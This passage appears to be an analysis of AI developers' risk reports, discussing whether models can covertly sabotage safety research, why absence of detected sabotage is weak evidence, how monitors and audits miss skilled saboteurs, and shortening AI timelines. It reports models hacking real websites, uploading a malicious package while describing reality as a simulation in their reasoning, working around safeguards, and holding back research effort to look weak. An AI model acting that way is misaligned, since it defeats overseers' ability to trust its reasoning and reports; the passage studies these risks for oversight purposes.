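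A central claim of the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine human oversight. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of their ability to reason out of sight, omit things from their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to act. METR also said in October that current AI systems are bad at concealing misbehaviour. Thezvi agrees that the report's claim is probably true for now, though he doubts some of the evidence. Anthropic admits that the claim could be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail too.

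One of the cybersecurity incidents gives some reason for caution about relying on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to a public software library. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. The incident did not involve subtle sabotage, and people could read the reasoning afterwards. But a reviewer who relied on the reasoning alone might have concluded that the model was honestly mistaken.

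### From no sabotage seen to no ability

Developers have found plenty of misbehaviour but no confirmed case of a model deliberately steering safety research to a false conclusion in real use. This does not show that models cannot do it, because successful sabotage would go undetected. For most other abilities, a lack of known successes would be fair evidence of inability. If thousands of people asked a model to translate Finnish and it never managed to, we would conclude that it could not.

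Suppose we think there is a 90 per cent chance that a model will not try to sabotage research, a 5 per cent chance that it is a clumsy saboteur, and a 5 per cent chance that it is a skilled one. Suppose also that a few months of monitoring would miss a clumsy saboteur 5 per cent of the time and a skilled one 90 per cent of the time. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance that the model is a clumsy saboteur falls to about 0.3 per cent, but the chance that it is a skilled one falls only to about 4.7 per cent. It is still far more likely that the model is not trying, in which case we can't infer from its record what it could do.

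METR relied partly on this kind of record when it reviewed the February assessment. It was more confident that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is reasonable evidence about harms that people notice quickly, but much weaker evidence about false research results. If later work exposes half of such results within two years, as in the earlier example, it would expose only about 4 per cent of them in six weeks.

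The inference also depends on whether anyone is looking. Thezvi points out that in one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The models needed no skill at concealment to go unnoticed until events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its records. Since then, Anthropic has reported that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. This is better evidence than no detections at all, because it shows that the monitoring can catch something. But the percentage includes only the cases that were caught, which are likely to be the clumsier ones.

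A better way to measure ability is to ask a model to sabotage something in a safe setting and see how well it does. This removes the problem of motive only if the model makes a full effort. Anthropic had little confidence in the results of one such test of Opus 4.6 because it had clearly failed to get the model's best effort. Low scores are therefore less conclusive than high ones, although consistently low scores across many tests and models would be hard to dismiss.

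Developers can also test the people and tools that do the checking, as planted-error trials do. Anthropic describes an exercise in which an automated audit looked for problems in ten models that researchers had set up to behave oddly. The audit caught seven. One of the three it missed held back its effort on research in a way that the auditors could mistake for ordinary weakness. One case is not much evidence, and Anthropic has since improved its methods. But developers should give little weight to an audit that finds no such behaviour until audits reliably catch it in models known to have it.

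### How long the period could last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of the update's contributors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development substantially. Previously, even the one with the shortest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

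Their main evidence is METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

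Others think these forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his figures do not directly contradict METR's. They are consistent with Epoch's finding that models with very high benchmark scores still fail at ordinary research work.

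Faster progress would shorten any period between T and D. A period that would last twelve months at the old pace would last six months at twice that pace and four months at three times that pace. If T is close to D, so that the period would last only three months at the old pace, it would last about six weeks at twice that pace.

Faster progress would also bring the period closer. If AI could replace researchers by the middle of 2027, a six-month period would be starting about now, at the end of 2026, and a six-week period would start in May 2027. Someone who expects AI to replace researchers very soon and thinks T is far below D should expect that some current systems, perhaps unreleased ones, are already near T. The Epoch results count against that combination of views, but they do not cover models that companies use only internally.

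A short period could do as much harm as a longer one. If a developer's AI produced 1,000 studies a week, the developer would receive 6,000 in six weeks and have little time to repeat any before it had to decide whether to hand research over to AI. A model could also pass T and then D between two published risk assessments. Anthropic expects to release a risk report every three to six months, and the one from August covered events only up to 15 July.
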